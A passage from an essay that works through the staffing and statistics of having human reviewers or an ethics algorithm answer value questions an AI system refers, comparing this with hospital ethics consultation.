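If each of the 1,000 referrals took a trained reviewer an hour, the service would need 125 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Most referrals would therefore have to go to the user or to the person affected, who could often settle the question in a few minutes. If users and affected people settled 95% of the referrals, reviewers would get 50 a day, which about six people could handle.

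A company may want to have another program, instead of a human reviewer, answer the questions its AI system refers. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* describes an algorithm, built by one clinical ethics program, that could solve only fairly simple cases. It agreed with human ethicists about three-quarters of the time. The ethicist Craig Klugman asks what should happen in the other 25%. At 1,000 referrals a day, ethicists would dispute about 250 of the algorithm's answers, and probably more, since the cases that reach a reviewer are unlikely to be simple.

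Large numbers do make it easier to estimate how many questions go unreferred, which hospitals find difficult. Suppose a company's system has a million conversations a day. If one in every 1,000 unreferred conversations contained a value question the system had missed, there would be 999 misses a day, about as many as the referrals. Reviewers would have to read about 10,000 unreferred conversations to find ten misses. A typical hospital service with three cases a year could never read that many records, but a small team at the company could do it in a few months.
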